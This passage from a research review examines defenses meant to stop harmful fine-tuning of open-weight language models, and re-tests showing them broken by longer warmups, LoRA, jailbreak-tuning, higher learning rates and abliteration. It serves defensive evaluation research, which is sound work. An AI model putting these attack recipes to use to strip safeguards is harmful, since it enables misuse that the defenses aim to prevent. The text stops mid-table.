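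An evaluator usually picks the template, but an attacker with the weights can pick a different one. The relevant accuracy for v1 is therefore the figure above 45%, which the attacker gets without any training.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the weakness to their training data. The conversations meant to preserve v1's ordinary abilities contained a significant amount of the biology it was supposed to lose. This would explain why v1 showed that knowledge when prompted in a chat format. They cleaned the data and trained v2 with the same method and settings. In the table, v2 stays near 25% with every prompt.

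### Instability in the first training steps

To find out why some attacks on TAR failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the training loss at each step. In the failed attacks, the loss rose sharply within the first few steps. The gradients at those steps were extremely large, and the resulting weight changes probably were too. Qi and colleagues suspect that these changes damaged the model too badly for the rest of the run to repair.

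This explanation led to the longer warmup, which keeps the first changes small. With it, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly toward zero. The success of an attack designed to remove the instability is good evidence that the instability was protecting the model, which the curves alone could not prove.

Tamirisa and colleagues interpret their own curves differently. In one attack of 1,000 steps, the loss never fell below 7, and the model's uncertainty about the next word was close to the maximum for roughly the first 200 steps. TAR trains for high uncertainty, so they take this as a sign that the method works as intended. The two interpretations are compatible, because TAR may have learned to produce high uncertainty after an attack by making the early steps of that attack go wrong.

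This account also fits their observation that when TAR kept accuracy on hazardous questions low after an attack, accuracy on ordinary questions was low too. Zloczower and colleagues class TAR with the defenses meant to keep a model safe rather than make it unusable, but in these attacks it seems to have worked at least partly by damaging the model's general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because they see preserving that ability as the attacker's problem. They acknowledge that ordinary users could also end up with a poor model if restricted material slipped into their training data.

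A defense that depends on the attack starting badly can look durable because it withstands a long attack, yet fail against one of the same length that begins more gently. Increasing the number of steps, the most obvious way to make a test harder, would not necessarily reveal this weakness.

### One average over 28 attacks

The original TAR paper described "extensive red teaming evaluations against 28 test-time adversaries". Its main table reported average accuracy across all 28 attacks on the biology safeguard. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 fine-tuned on the same dataset, with different learning rates, optimizers, schedules and batch sizes. Only two used LoRA, which broke the defense.

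Suppose, as an invented example, that 26 full fine-tuning attacks leave accuracy at 28% and the two LoRA attacks raise it to 65%. The average over all 28 attacks is about 31%, which looks like near-total success. The same measurements average about 47% if full fine-tuning and LoRA are weighted equally. An adversary who tried both methods would get 65%.

The 28 tests also provided less independent evidence than 28 unrelated tests would have. A defense that resists one way of training on one dataset will probably resist most close variations, so running many more such tests adds little. Qi and colleagues argue that an average should account for this clustering, and that the worst result matters more than the average for a security claim.

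The revised TAR paper still leads with average accuracy after an attack, now taken over 26 attacks. The average is 35.2% with TAR and 70.5% without it. Tamirisa and colleagues also chart the result of every attack and state in the text that robustness to LoRA varies, but the main table does not show where TAR fails.

### Side effects

TAR's developers had measured its cost to the model mainly with MMLU and reported a moderate loss. Qi and colleagues ran more benchmarks on both checkpoints before any attack:

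| Test | Undefended (%) | TAR v1 (%) | TAR v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, grade-school math | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH, harder math | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative answers | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
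| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

These figures favor TAR because Qi and colleagues ran the tests with and without the start marker and kept the model's better result. With the marker, v2 scored 0.1% on GSM8K.

The MMLU and GSM8K results differ because the two tests require different outputs from the model. For MMLU, Qi and colleagues again compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a model could score reasonably well without being able to write a sentence. GSM8K requires a worked solution, and v2 often began one and then produced unrelated fragments of words and code.

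Both checkpoints answered more harmful requests than the undefended model (bottom two rows). TAR's biology training did not target general refusals, and Qi and colleagues suggest that it made the model forget some of its earlier refusal training. A developer who used TAR to reduce one kind of misuse could therefore have increased several others.

The corrected checkpoint, v2, hid hazardous biology more reliably than v1 but was much worse at discussing ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 innocent biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked them by hand. They measured the fluency of the replies by their perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model. The average perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for v1 and 16.4 for v2.

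The developers knew that more protection meant less ability, and they chose a strong setting. According to Tamirisa and colleagues, reducing the weight on tamper resistance from 4 to 1 raised the model's accuracy on ordinary subjects from 54.7% to 62.5%, and its average accuracy on hazardous biology after an attack from 35.2% to 39.9%. Some developers might well prefer the weaker setting, though neither figure measures whether the model can still write coherently.

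### The developers' limits and corrections

In the RepNoise paper, Rosati and colleagues say that attackers can still defeat the defense with higher learning rates and more data, and they warn readers not to treat it as comprehensive. They also found that it fails when the attacker's harmful questions come from HEx-PHI instead of BeaverTails. They expect better results from a wider search over the defense's settings and a larger dataset for building it.

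None of these warnings applies to the finding about seeds, which came from learning rates and data for which the paper had reported success. Because of them, though, the failure on harmless data counts less against the paper, which had limited its main claim to harmful data similar to the data it used.

TAR's developers responded by correcting the contaminated data and the seed error and limiting their claim to attacks of hundreds of steps. The re-tests don't directly contradict this narrower claim, because Qi and colleagues measured accuracy after 1,000 steps. The developers' own repeats also gave varying results at that length.

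However, the 26 attacks in the revised paper don't include the schedule that broke TAR most reliably. Three use warmups of 30 steps each. The paper therefore doesn't show whether TAR can withstand even 500 steps of an attack with a longer warmup.

Qi and colleagues credit both teams with early progress on a hard problem and accept that such defenses may make attacks harder in some cases. TAR did make several attacks less reliable, but an adversary who has read about the longer warmup no longer faces that difficulty.

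### How far two cases generalize

These re-tests refute the original broad claims for RepNoise and TAR, because a claim to withstand a whole class of attacks is false if one attack in the class succeeds. They are much weaker evidence about other defenses. Vaccine, Booster and SEAM work differently and may not share TAR's dependence on unstable early steps. Even the evidence on RepNoise and TAR comes only from the released checkpoints, each built on one fairly small Llama model.

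The two cases are also not a random sample. Qi and colleagues chose papers that stated their assumptions and failure conditions clearly, which made a fair re-test possible. Defenses in papers with vaguer claims might be stronger or weaker. The results also don't estimate how often a typical small change breaks a defense, because Qi and colleagues looked for changes that would break it, as an adversary does.

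The problems with the evaluations are more likely to recur in other papers than the weaknesses of the defenses. A single data order, an untested training program or an average over near-identical attacks can hide a failure in any defense. If a paper relies on one of these, the evidence for its reported gain is weaker, though the defense may still be sound.

Li and colleagues note that small changes in learning rate can make RepNoise collapse, and that defenses against bounded changes also weaken as the share of harmful data grows. They suggest that defenses applied before release may share limits against adaptive attacks.

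RepNoise's lead developer has since made a theoretical argument that applies beyond these two defenses. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note that no existing method of resisting harmful training has a theoretical guarantee. They treat these methods as attempts to slow training, and present one that provably does so when nobody tries to get around it. But they also prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training against a broad class of these methods, including their own, by making the model larger. The required increase in size is only linear, so they conclude that future defenses will have to do something other than slow training.

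## Large sweeps of attack settings and longer attacks

Qi and colleagues broke RepNoise and TAR by hand, changing a few details of an attack at a time. Two studies from 2026 tested 14 defenses between them, including TAR, but gave each one less attention. One used a program to search for the most damaging settings of each attack. The other kept the settings fixed and ran the attack for much longer than usual.

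### Nine attacks on 21 models

The search is part of TamperBench, a testing toolkit by Hossain and colleagues. They used it on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the defenses' developers.

Two of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmless text from books, to represent accidental damage. Three train it on harmful questions and answers, one using full fine-tuning, one using LoRA and one using a French translation of the data. Three more are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds jailbreak-style wording to the harmful training examples. The ninth alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

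Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of 21 models and eight fine-tuning attacks, or 6,720 fine-tuning runs in total. A program used the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for later ones. They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts with a judge that rates each response from 0 to 1. A response scores higher if it complies and gives specific, convincing content. They discarded every trial that exceeded their 10% limit on MMLU-Pro losses, then kept the most harmful of the rest.

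Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning that gives each harmful request an innocent-sounding purpose. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for full fine-tuning on plain harmful examples and 0.81 for LoRA. Once the program had tuned each attack, the choice among these three made little difference on average.

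Smaller models scored somewhat lower on harmfulness, mostly because they gave lower-quality answers. The smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84, but they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time). A harmfulness score that takes answer quality into account can therefore make a less capable model look well protected.

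Larger models did no better. In a shorter search using LoRA, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

The search probably missed stronger attacks because it maximized harmfulness and applied the capability limit only afterward. It may have used many of its 40 trials on settings that ruined the model's capabilities, whereas an adversary would search for harmfulness and capability together. However, every maximum is slightly inflated because it was measured on the same prompts used to select the winning settings.

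The results for harmless training data are also worst cases, so Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score of 0.35 after those two attacks overstates the damage an ordinary user should expect.

### What TAR gained and what it cost

Most of the five released defenses did little against the malicious attacks. CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful prompts in similar ways, had a worst score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It did somewhat better on harmless data, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26.

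TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, to about 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Guessing would give about 10%, because each question has ten options. Part of the loss came from the answer format, since the TAR model gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the responses instead, the score rose to 24%, so most of the loss was not due to the format.

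This makes the 0.12 hard to interpret. The capability limit is relative to each model's starting score, so an attacked TAR model could pass with about 16%, while an attacked undefended model needed about 40%. A less capable model also writes less convincing harmful answers, which lowers its harmfulness score even when it complies.

After the malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Three of the other defenses, ReFAT, RR and LAT, refused at close to the undefended model's rate.

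Hossain and colleagues measured MMLU-Pro on 560 questions, so a score of 18% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, nearly as large as the 1.8-point loss that the limit allowed the TAR model. Using the same questions before and after the attack removes some of the noise, but chance may still have excluded a few attacks that did the model no real damage. That would make TAR look more resistant than it is.

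### Seven defenses rebuilt from scratch

Hossain and colleagues also wrote or adapted code for seven defenses and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which gave them another 21 defended models. They first checked each one with a milder test, usually based on the defense's original paper, and then attacked it with the same search.

| Defense | Milder check of the copy | Average harmfulness after the malicious attacks |
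|---|---|---|
| Booster | Harmfulness 0.03, against 0.18 undefended | Within 0.04 of undefended |
| SDD | Resisted fine-tuning on 10 examples | Within 0.04 of undefended |
| CRL | Jailbreaks succeeded 5% of the time, against 15% | Within 0.04 of undefended |
| RSN-Tune | No benefit found | Within 0.04 of undefended |
| CTRL | Harmfulness 0.37, against 0.58 undefended | At least 0.70 |
| T-Vaccine | 7% harmful responses after training on 10% harmful data | At least 0.70 |
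| TAR | Harmfulness 0.717, against 0.760 undefended | 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 0.85; no effect on the other two |

The first four results in the last column are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and those for CTRL and T-Vaccine are for the two Llama models.

The middle column helps distinguish a method's weaknesses from errors in its reimplementation. Booster, CTRL and T-Vaccine clearly worked in the milder tests, so coding errors are unlikely to explain their failure under the search. The case of RSN-Tune is less clear. Its reimplementation showed no benefit even against harmless fine-tuning, but neither did the original developers' code. CRL's check involved no fine-tuning because its developers meant it to stop attacks on prompts and internal representations.

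CTRL and T-Vaccine also reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, which is no better than guessing. The CTRL models often repeated the answer to one of the worked examples in the prompt. CTRL works by rewriting its training data, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same mix of data without the rewriting did just as much damage. The damage therefore seems to come from the data or the training settings rather than the rewriting.

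### Tuning the defense as well as the attack

Hossain and colleagues mostly ran the rebuilt defenses with the default settings from their original papers. They changed two defaults that clearly didn't work. They trained CTRL for 5 epochs instead of 50, because 50 made the model forget too much, and they raised SDD's learning rate 40-fold, because the original rate had little effect. Otherwise, they tried 40 settings for each attack but only one for each defense.

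To see how much this mattered, they tuned two defenses, Booster and TAR-V. The latter is a simplified version of TAR that simulates an attack of one step instead of 64. They tuned both against a weakened LoRA attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, because several defenses were designed for milder threats. The procedure had three stages:

1. Search 40 settings of the weakened attack on the undefended model and keep the most harmful.
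2. Try 30 settings of the defense against that one attack and keep the safest model.
3. Search again for the best weakened and full-strength attacks on the chosen model.

The third stage is essential, because a defense tuned against one attack setting may simply have learned to resist that setting.

Under the weakened attack, tuning cut Booster's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. TAR-V's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.39 to 0.22. In five of the six combinations of defense and model, the tuned version also lost less general ability than the default one. For example, the default version of Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points, and the tuned version lowered it by 8.

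Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defenses reached at least 0.82.

A re-test at default settings thus measures only one version of a method, which may be a poor one. Testing only the default Booster on Qwen3-8B would have led to the false conclusion that Booster gives little protection even against mild attacks. Its defaults date from 2024, before Qwen3 existed, so they weren't chosen for that model.

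Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, found something similar for abliteration, a different threat in which an attacker edits the weights to remove the internal signal behind refusals. They tried 100 versions of each of five defenses on Qwen2.5-7B and scored them on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines safety, response quality and retained knowledge. For most of the defenses, the best version beat the default, by up to 0.32. The best of 100 versions will score higher than a typical one partly by chance, but probably not by that much.

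None of this justifies claims about models that developers have already released, because an adversary attacks the released weights, and better settings that the developer might have used don't protect them. Default settings are a problem only when someone uses a re-test to draw a conclusion about the method as a whole.

The figure of 0.82 is also limited because Hossain and colleagues tuned the defenses only against the weakened attack. Some untried settings of Booster might resist the strong attack better. Testing 30 versions of a defense, with a new 40-trial search against each, would take 1,200 attack runs for one attack on one model.

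### What the search held fixed

TamperBench comes closer to a multiverse analysis than any earlier test of these defenses, but it leaves out several dimensions. Every fine-tuning attack used the AdamW optimizer, 1,350 training examples and a batch size of 16. All the harmful examples came from one source, in English or French. The search did not include the random seed, and the attack on internal representations used a single setting because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. The headline results also rely on one benchmark and one judge, GPT-4o-mini with StrongREJECT's scoring rules.

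Hossain and colleagues checked two of these choices on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a smaller LoRA attack and 70 trials per variant. Adding two other optimizers to the search produced no stronger attack. Increasing the harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.70, so a fixed dataset may have lowered the scores somewhat. The optimizer result is weaker evidence, because a defended model may respond differently to the optimizers.

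These omissions don't undermine the finding that every model has a damaging attack, because adding more optimizers, datasets or seeds could only raise a model's highest harmfulness score. But they make the size of a defense's gain less certain, because a wider search might raise that score more for one model than for the other.

The judge is different because the analyst chooses it, and another judge could raise or lower the scores. When Hossain and colleagues rescored the responses with a small model trained for the purpose, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.76 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.70 for CRL and 0.41 for TAR. TAR was again the most resistant of the five released defenses, but with this judge its advantage looked large.

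The search also concentrated on the most harmful settings, so it can't show how a defense performs across the whole range. Answering the multiverse question would require testing both models on a range of settings chosen in advance.

### Training for longer

The longest attacks in TamperBench ran for 1,024 steps. Zloczower and colleagues trained for 3,375 steps and measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points along the way, plotting the results as what they call cost curves. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, also tracks the model throughout fine-tuning, and reduces the curve to one number, the tamper resistance integral.

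The experiment covered six defenses: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. These represent every loss template except the removal of harmful information, or three of the four. Zloczower and colleagues applied each defense to Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β, then attacked every model at three peak learning rates (0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001). This gave 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 defended runs, plus 12 on the undefended models.

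Each attack used LoRA to train on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails for three epochs. The attack wasn't designed to defeat any particular defense, so tailoring doesn't explain the failures. The defenses had a fairer chance than in most re-tests, because Zloczower and colleagues tuned four of the six for both safety and capability.

All 72 defended models ended more harmful than they began. Their scores rose by 0.022 to 0.520 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average rise of 0.372. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defenses lowered the final score by at most 0.013. The judge was the small trained version of StrongREJECT, which tends to give lower scores than GPT-4o-mini, so these figures are not comparable with TamperBench's headline scores.

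That all 72 became more harmful is weaker evidence than it sounds. A model that rises by 0.022 counts as a failure by this standard, even if an undefended model under the same attack rises by 0.5. The comparison with the undefended model is more informative, and it varied considerably. Four runs at the highest learning rate show the range:

| Defense and model | Final harmfulness | Capability at release | Final capability |
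|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

In the first row, the attack succeeded completely. The model started with a harm score of 0.013 and became both more harmful and more capable.

In the second row, the attack made the model harmful but reduced its capability by about 13%. That loss would exceed a 10% limit, although a copy saved earlier in the run might have stayed within it. The loss is also much smaller than the collapse CTRAP is meant to cause.

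VAA on Qwen3 damaged the attacker's model more. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped to about the level of guessing. This result is useful for defense, even though VAA was designed to keep a model safe rather than to break it.

VAA on Zephyr is the clear exception, with harmfulness no higher than 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. But the defense lowered the model's capability score before the attack to 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. On Llama-3.1, VAA and the other five defenses all ended about as harmful as the undefended model, so VAA's success may depend on something specific to Zephyr. Zloczower and colleagues also note that an even longer attack might overcome VAA on Zephyr.

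The attacks' extra length explains less of the result than one might expect. In most of the runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over about the same amount of training as for the undefended model, so many of these defenses had already failed before the last two epochs. These runs don't show exactly how early an attacker could have stopped, because the learning rate was still warming up for the first 337 steps and a shorter attack would have used a shorter warmup.

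Each run used a single seed for both the defense and the attack. The three learning rates are different attacks rather than repeats, so the experiment doesn't measure chance variation. A difference of 0.01 between two defenses on Llama-3.1 therefore can't be distinguished from chance, and a second run of VAA on Zephyr might give a different result. The broad pattern is more reliable because it appears in 24 separately trained defended models.

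The comparison between defenses has two other limitations. The defense settings were chosen partly using the same questions that measured capability, so the capability scores at release may be slightly inflated. SAM-unlearning was originally a method for removing knowledge of hazardous biology. Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to general refusals, so its failure here may not mean that it fails at its original purpose.

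### Failure after 100 steps

A much shorter attack can also leave defended models about as harmful as an undefended one. Brugere and colleagues applied seven defenses separately to Llama-3.2-1B, then fine-tuned each defended model on harmful data for only 100 steps, with three seeds. The undefended model had a harmfulness score of 0.727, and the defended models scored between 0.705 and 0.790. Four of the seven were more harmful than the undefended model.

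This is weak evidence about fine-tuning defenses as a group. Of the seven defenses, only Booster was built mainly to resist harmful fine-tuning, and it scored 0.759 at its default settings, which the tuning experiments suggest may not be its best. Most of the others target abliteration or jailbreaks, and one of them, ART, is meant to be combined with a fine-tuning defense. The experiment also used only one very small model, but it does show that resistance to one way of changing a model need not carry over to another. INSEP, the defense that Brugere and colleagues propose, kept harmfulness to 0.146 under the worst abliteration attack, but harmfulness was 0.717 after the 100 steps of fine-tuning.

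*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning remain brittle when an attacker manipulates a model's prompts or internal representations without training it.

### PATCHER, a defense with better results

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) provides the most favorable recent evidence. It introduces PATCHER, a defense that, like TAR, attacks the model during defensive training. TAR needs a new simulated attack for every defensive update, so long attacks take a great deal of compute. PATCHER runs one 300-step attack, records the total change in the weights, and reuses that change for the next 1,000 updates.

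If θ is the current weights and δ the recorded change, each update lowers

α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ),

where *L* is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests and α is 0.5. The model thus learns to refuse both as it is and after someone has added the attack's change to its weights. The whole cycle repeats 15 times, with a new attack each time, and takes a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

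The paper also gives a theoretical reason for simulating long attacks. Let T_train be the number of steps in the simulated attack, T_test the number in the real one and η the learning rate. For a small η, the relative error in the defense's training signal is at most about

η [ *a* T_test + *b* (T_test − T_train) ],

where *a* and *b* depend on how quickly the gradients change. A longer simulated attack shrinks the second term. Reusing δ adds an error proportional only to η², which is why the shortcut costs little. In experiments, protection improved quickly as the simulated attack grew from 50 steps to 300, then leveled off. The proof assumes that the real attack uses the same data and learning rate as the simulated one, and an adversary can change both.

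The main test used full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps, with 200 harmful examples among 1,000. Averaged over five seeds and three benchmarks, 20.9% of responses were harmful with PATCHER and 51.1% with ordinary safety training. This 30.2-point gain is far larger than the variation between seeds. PATCHER's developers then varied the share of harmful data and the number of steps. Averaged over the shares tested, PATCHER cut harmful responses by 44% to 59%, depending on the benchmark. Averaged over the numbers of steps, it cut them by 41% to 51%. Its advantage did not shrink as training continued, but it did shrink as the fine-tuning dataset grew.

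The paper's comparison with older defenses is partly fair. The researchers tried eight settings of Vaccine and 16 of Booster and used the best of each, but both did worse than ordinary safety training. Poor settings are therefore a less likely explanation for Vaccine's similar result in the tests of *Antibody*. TAR did worst, with over 90% of its responses harmful on two of the benchmarks, but the researchers had kept most of its original settings and limited its training to match the other methods. On Llama-3-8B, they used the checkpoint that TAR's developers had released, which beat ordinary safety training on two of three benchmarks.

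PATCHER's default test closely resembles its training. Both use BeaverTails for harmful data, AdamW as the optimizer, a batch size of 4 and a learning rate of 0.00001. The developers also tested attacks that depart from this, and the learning rate mattered a great deal:

| Learning rate | Ordinary safety training, harmful responses (%) | PATCHER, harmful responses (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
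| 0.00001 | 51.1 | 20.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.00002 | 57.3 | 44.7 | 12.6 |
| 0.00005 | 79.9 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
| 0.0001 | 70.2 | 59.1 | 11.1 |

Doubling the learning rate removed more than half the gain. An adversary who tried all four rates would choose 0.00005 against either model, so the worst-case gain is 15.5 points, about half the headline figure. The paper reports only harmful responses for these attacks, so this calculation ignores any capability limit. The developers acknowledge the weakness and suggest adding other learning rates and optimizers to the simulated attacks, much as TAR's developers suggested for theirs.

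Other changes reduced the gain further. With an optimizer called RMSProp, PATCHER's harmful-response rate rose to 44.9%, compared with 55.7% for ordinary safety training. The optimizer can therefore matter for a defended model, although TamperBench found no effect on the strongest attack against an undefended one. With LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00005, the gains were 6.5 and 10.6 points at the two ranks tested. When the attack first trained the model away from its own refusals for 200 steps, PATCHER did worse than ordinary safety training, with 28.1% harmful responses against 21.3%. Unlike the main test, these variations were reported without the spread across seeds, so the smallest differences may be noise.

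PATCHER still had the lowest rate of harmful responses in most of the adaptive tests its developers published. It also kept an advantage on larger models. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered the rate from 90.7% to 56.4% on AdvBench, one of the three benchmarks, but 56.4% is still too high to consider the model safe.

PATCHER's main reported gain also depends on the judge. The main results count a response as harmful only if the language model Qwen3-Max gives it the highest of five scores. When the developers repeated the main comparison with four other language models as judges, PATCHER still had the lower rate of harmful responses each time, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points instead of 30. The gap shrank mostly because the measured rate for the model with ordinary safety training fell from 51.1% to between 13.5% and 21.6%.

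## Seeds, datasets and hyperparameters in ordinary fine-tuning

The large sweeps were designed to find the most damaging settings. The typical result also matters to people who fine-tune models for legitimate purposes, but it is hard to measure because the effect of ordinary fine-tuning on safety can vary a lot between runs and even more between datasets.

### One setup and five seeds

Fraser and colleagues checked how repeatable a safety measurement is when nobody is attacking the model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, using LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00002. They ran each of the four model and dataset combinations with five seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs, which gave 100 checkpoints. Training the Llama model on its own answers gave another 50.

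Fine-tuning on the human-written or public data made both models substantially more harmful with every seed, so the basic finding holds up well, but the size of the effect is less certain. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

The 0.09 gap was the widest in the experiment. It includes some random variation in the responses, which the models generated at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 prompts, that variation gives the score a standard deviation of at most about 0.02, so the scores of five identical models would usually differ by less than 0.05. Much of the gap therefore probably came from training.

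The Llama models scored higher on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0. But the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that someone who tested only one model could have found the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and the resulting models were on average safer than the original. They suspect that OpenAI applies its own safety measures during or after fine-tuning. Results from open-weight models may therefore not apply to models fine-tuned through a hosted service.

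### Noise from training, responses and scoring

When two defenses get different scores, the difference may come from the seeds used in training, the randomness of the responses or inconsistent scoring. Let σ_t, σ_s and σ_j be the standard deviations that these three sources add to a harmfulness score. If an evaluator trains *r* models per defense, collects *s* sets of responses from each and scores each set *j* times, the average score has a variance of

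σ_t² / *r* + σ_s² / (*r s*) + σ_j² / (*r s j*).

The variance of the difference between two defenses is the sum of their two variances. As an invented example, let σ_t be 0.03, σ_s 0.02 and σ_j 0.005 for both:

| Testing of each defense | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|
| One model, one set of responses, one scoring | 0.051 |
| One model, one set of responses, five scorings | 0.051 |
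| One model, five sets of responses, one scoring each | 0.044 |
| Five models, one set of responses each, one scoring each | 0.023 |

With one model per defense, the measured results of two equally good defenses would differ by more than 0.05 about a third of the time. Training more models per defense reduces this noise most. Collecting more responses from the same model takes little compute but barely reduces it, because every response comes from the same training run. Whether some attacks on RepNoise and TAR succeeded also depended on the seed.

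Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the noise from sampling and scoring responses, without any fine-tuning. Four released models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five seeds at each temperature. The seeds affected only word sampling. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

At a temperature of 1, between 13% and 24% of prompts received different labels across the five seeds, depending on the model. Even at 0, when a model should always give the same response, 5% to 12% did. At 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to only 18% of prompts, probably because of small rounding differences in the processor's arithmetic.

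Some of the variation came from the judge. When a model gave five identical responses to a prompt at temperature 0, the judge sometimes labeled them differently. This happened for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama 3.1 and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. The judge ran at temperature 1, which likely contributed.

These figures overstate how much a harmfulness score would move. A prompt that changes from refusal to compliance can offset one that changes the other way, and many changes are only to or from the middle label, partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of prompts with changing labels, across all temperatures and seeds, fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

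### Task accuracy and incoherent answers

Repeated runs can average out random noise, but researchers still have to choose the settings. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* for choosing the settings with which the model learns its task best.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on five harmless datasets. One was Alpaca, and the other four have answers that a program can check: GSM8K (grade-school math), Science10k (science questions with reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). For each model and dataset, they tried two LoRA ranks and two choices of which layers to train, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. This gave 4 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 400 checkpoints.

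Each checkpoint answered 1,840 safety questions from SORRY-Bench, XSTest and two parts of BeaverTails. The main judge was Llama Guard 3, which flags harmful content. For the models trained on Alpaca, a second judge, from SORRY-Bench, labeled whether the model had complied with each request.

Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. By the last epoch, when accuracy was usually highest, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B was safer. Only Llama-3.2-1B had become more harmful on average.

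An earlier study by Fraser and colleagues instead found that harmfulness rose or stayed level over five epochs. The choice of judge may explain part of the conflict. Fraser and colleagues used the SORRY-Bench judge, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that for Llama-3.2-1B, the Llama Guard score often fell between the first and last epochs while the SORRY-Bench score rose. The results also depended on the test questions. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on one of the BeaverTails sets.

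Some of the highest harmfulness scores were errors. Training on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and training on BoolQ teaches it to answer "true" or "false". Some models began to answer everything that way. One replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder. Llama Guard labeled many such answers unsafe, probably because they were unlike its training data. After training on ARC's science questions, the most accurate Qwen3-4B model scored 48.7% for harmfulness, compared with 27.0% for the original. Much of that increase was probably due to the model losing its ability to write a relevant reply, rather than becoming less safe.

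Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of answers alongside their safety, because a meaningless answer isn't evidence that a model is safe, and incoherent text usually has high perplexity. They also cite research in which models gave harmful answers once the requests came as multiple-choice questions, so a model trained on that format needs a safety test in the same format.

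### SafeLoRA once accuracy counts

SafeLoRA is a defense that someone applies after fine-tuning, with no extra data or training. For each part of the model that LoRA changed, it computes *V*, the aligned model's weights minus those of the version before alignment. This difference represents what alignment changed. If Δ*W* is the change from fine-tuning, SafeLoRA computes the projection

*P*Δ*W*, where *P* = *V V*ᵀ / ‖*V*‖.

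SafeLoRA then measures the cosine similarity between Δ*W* and *P*Δ*W*. If the similarity is at or below a threshold τ, it replaces Δ*W* with *P*Δ*W*. Otherwise it leaves Δ*W* unchanged.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate LoRA checkpoint with two SafeLoRA checkpoints, the least harmful and the most accurate. Each cell below gives accuracy, then harmfulness, in percent:

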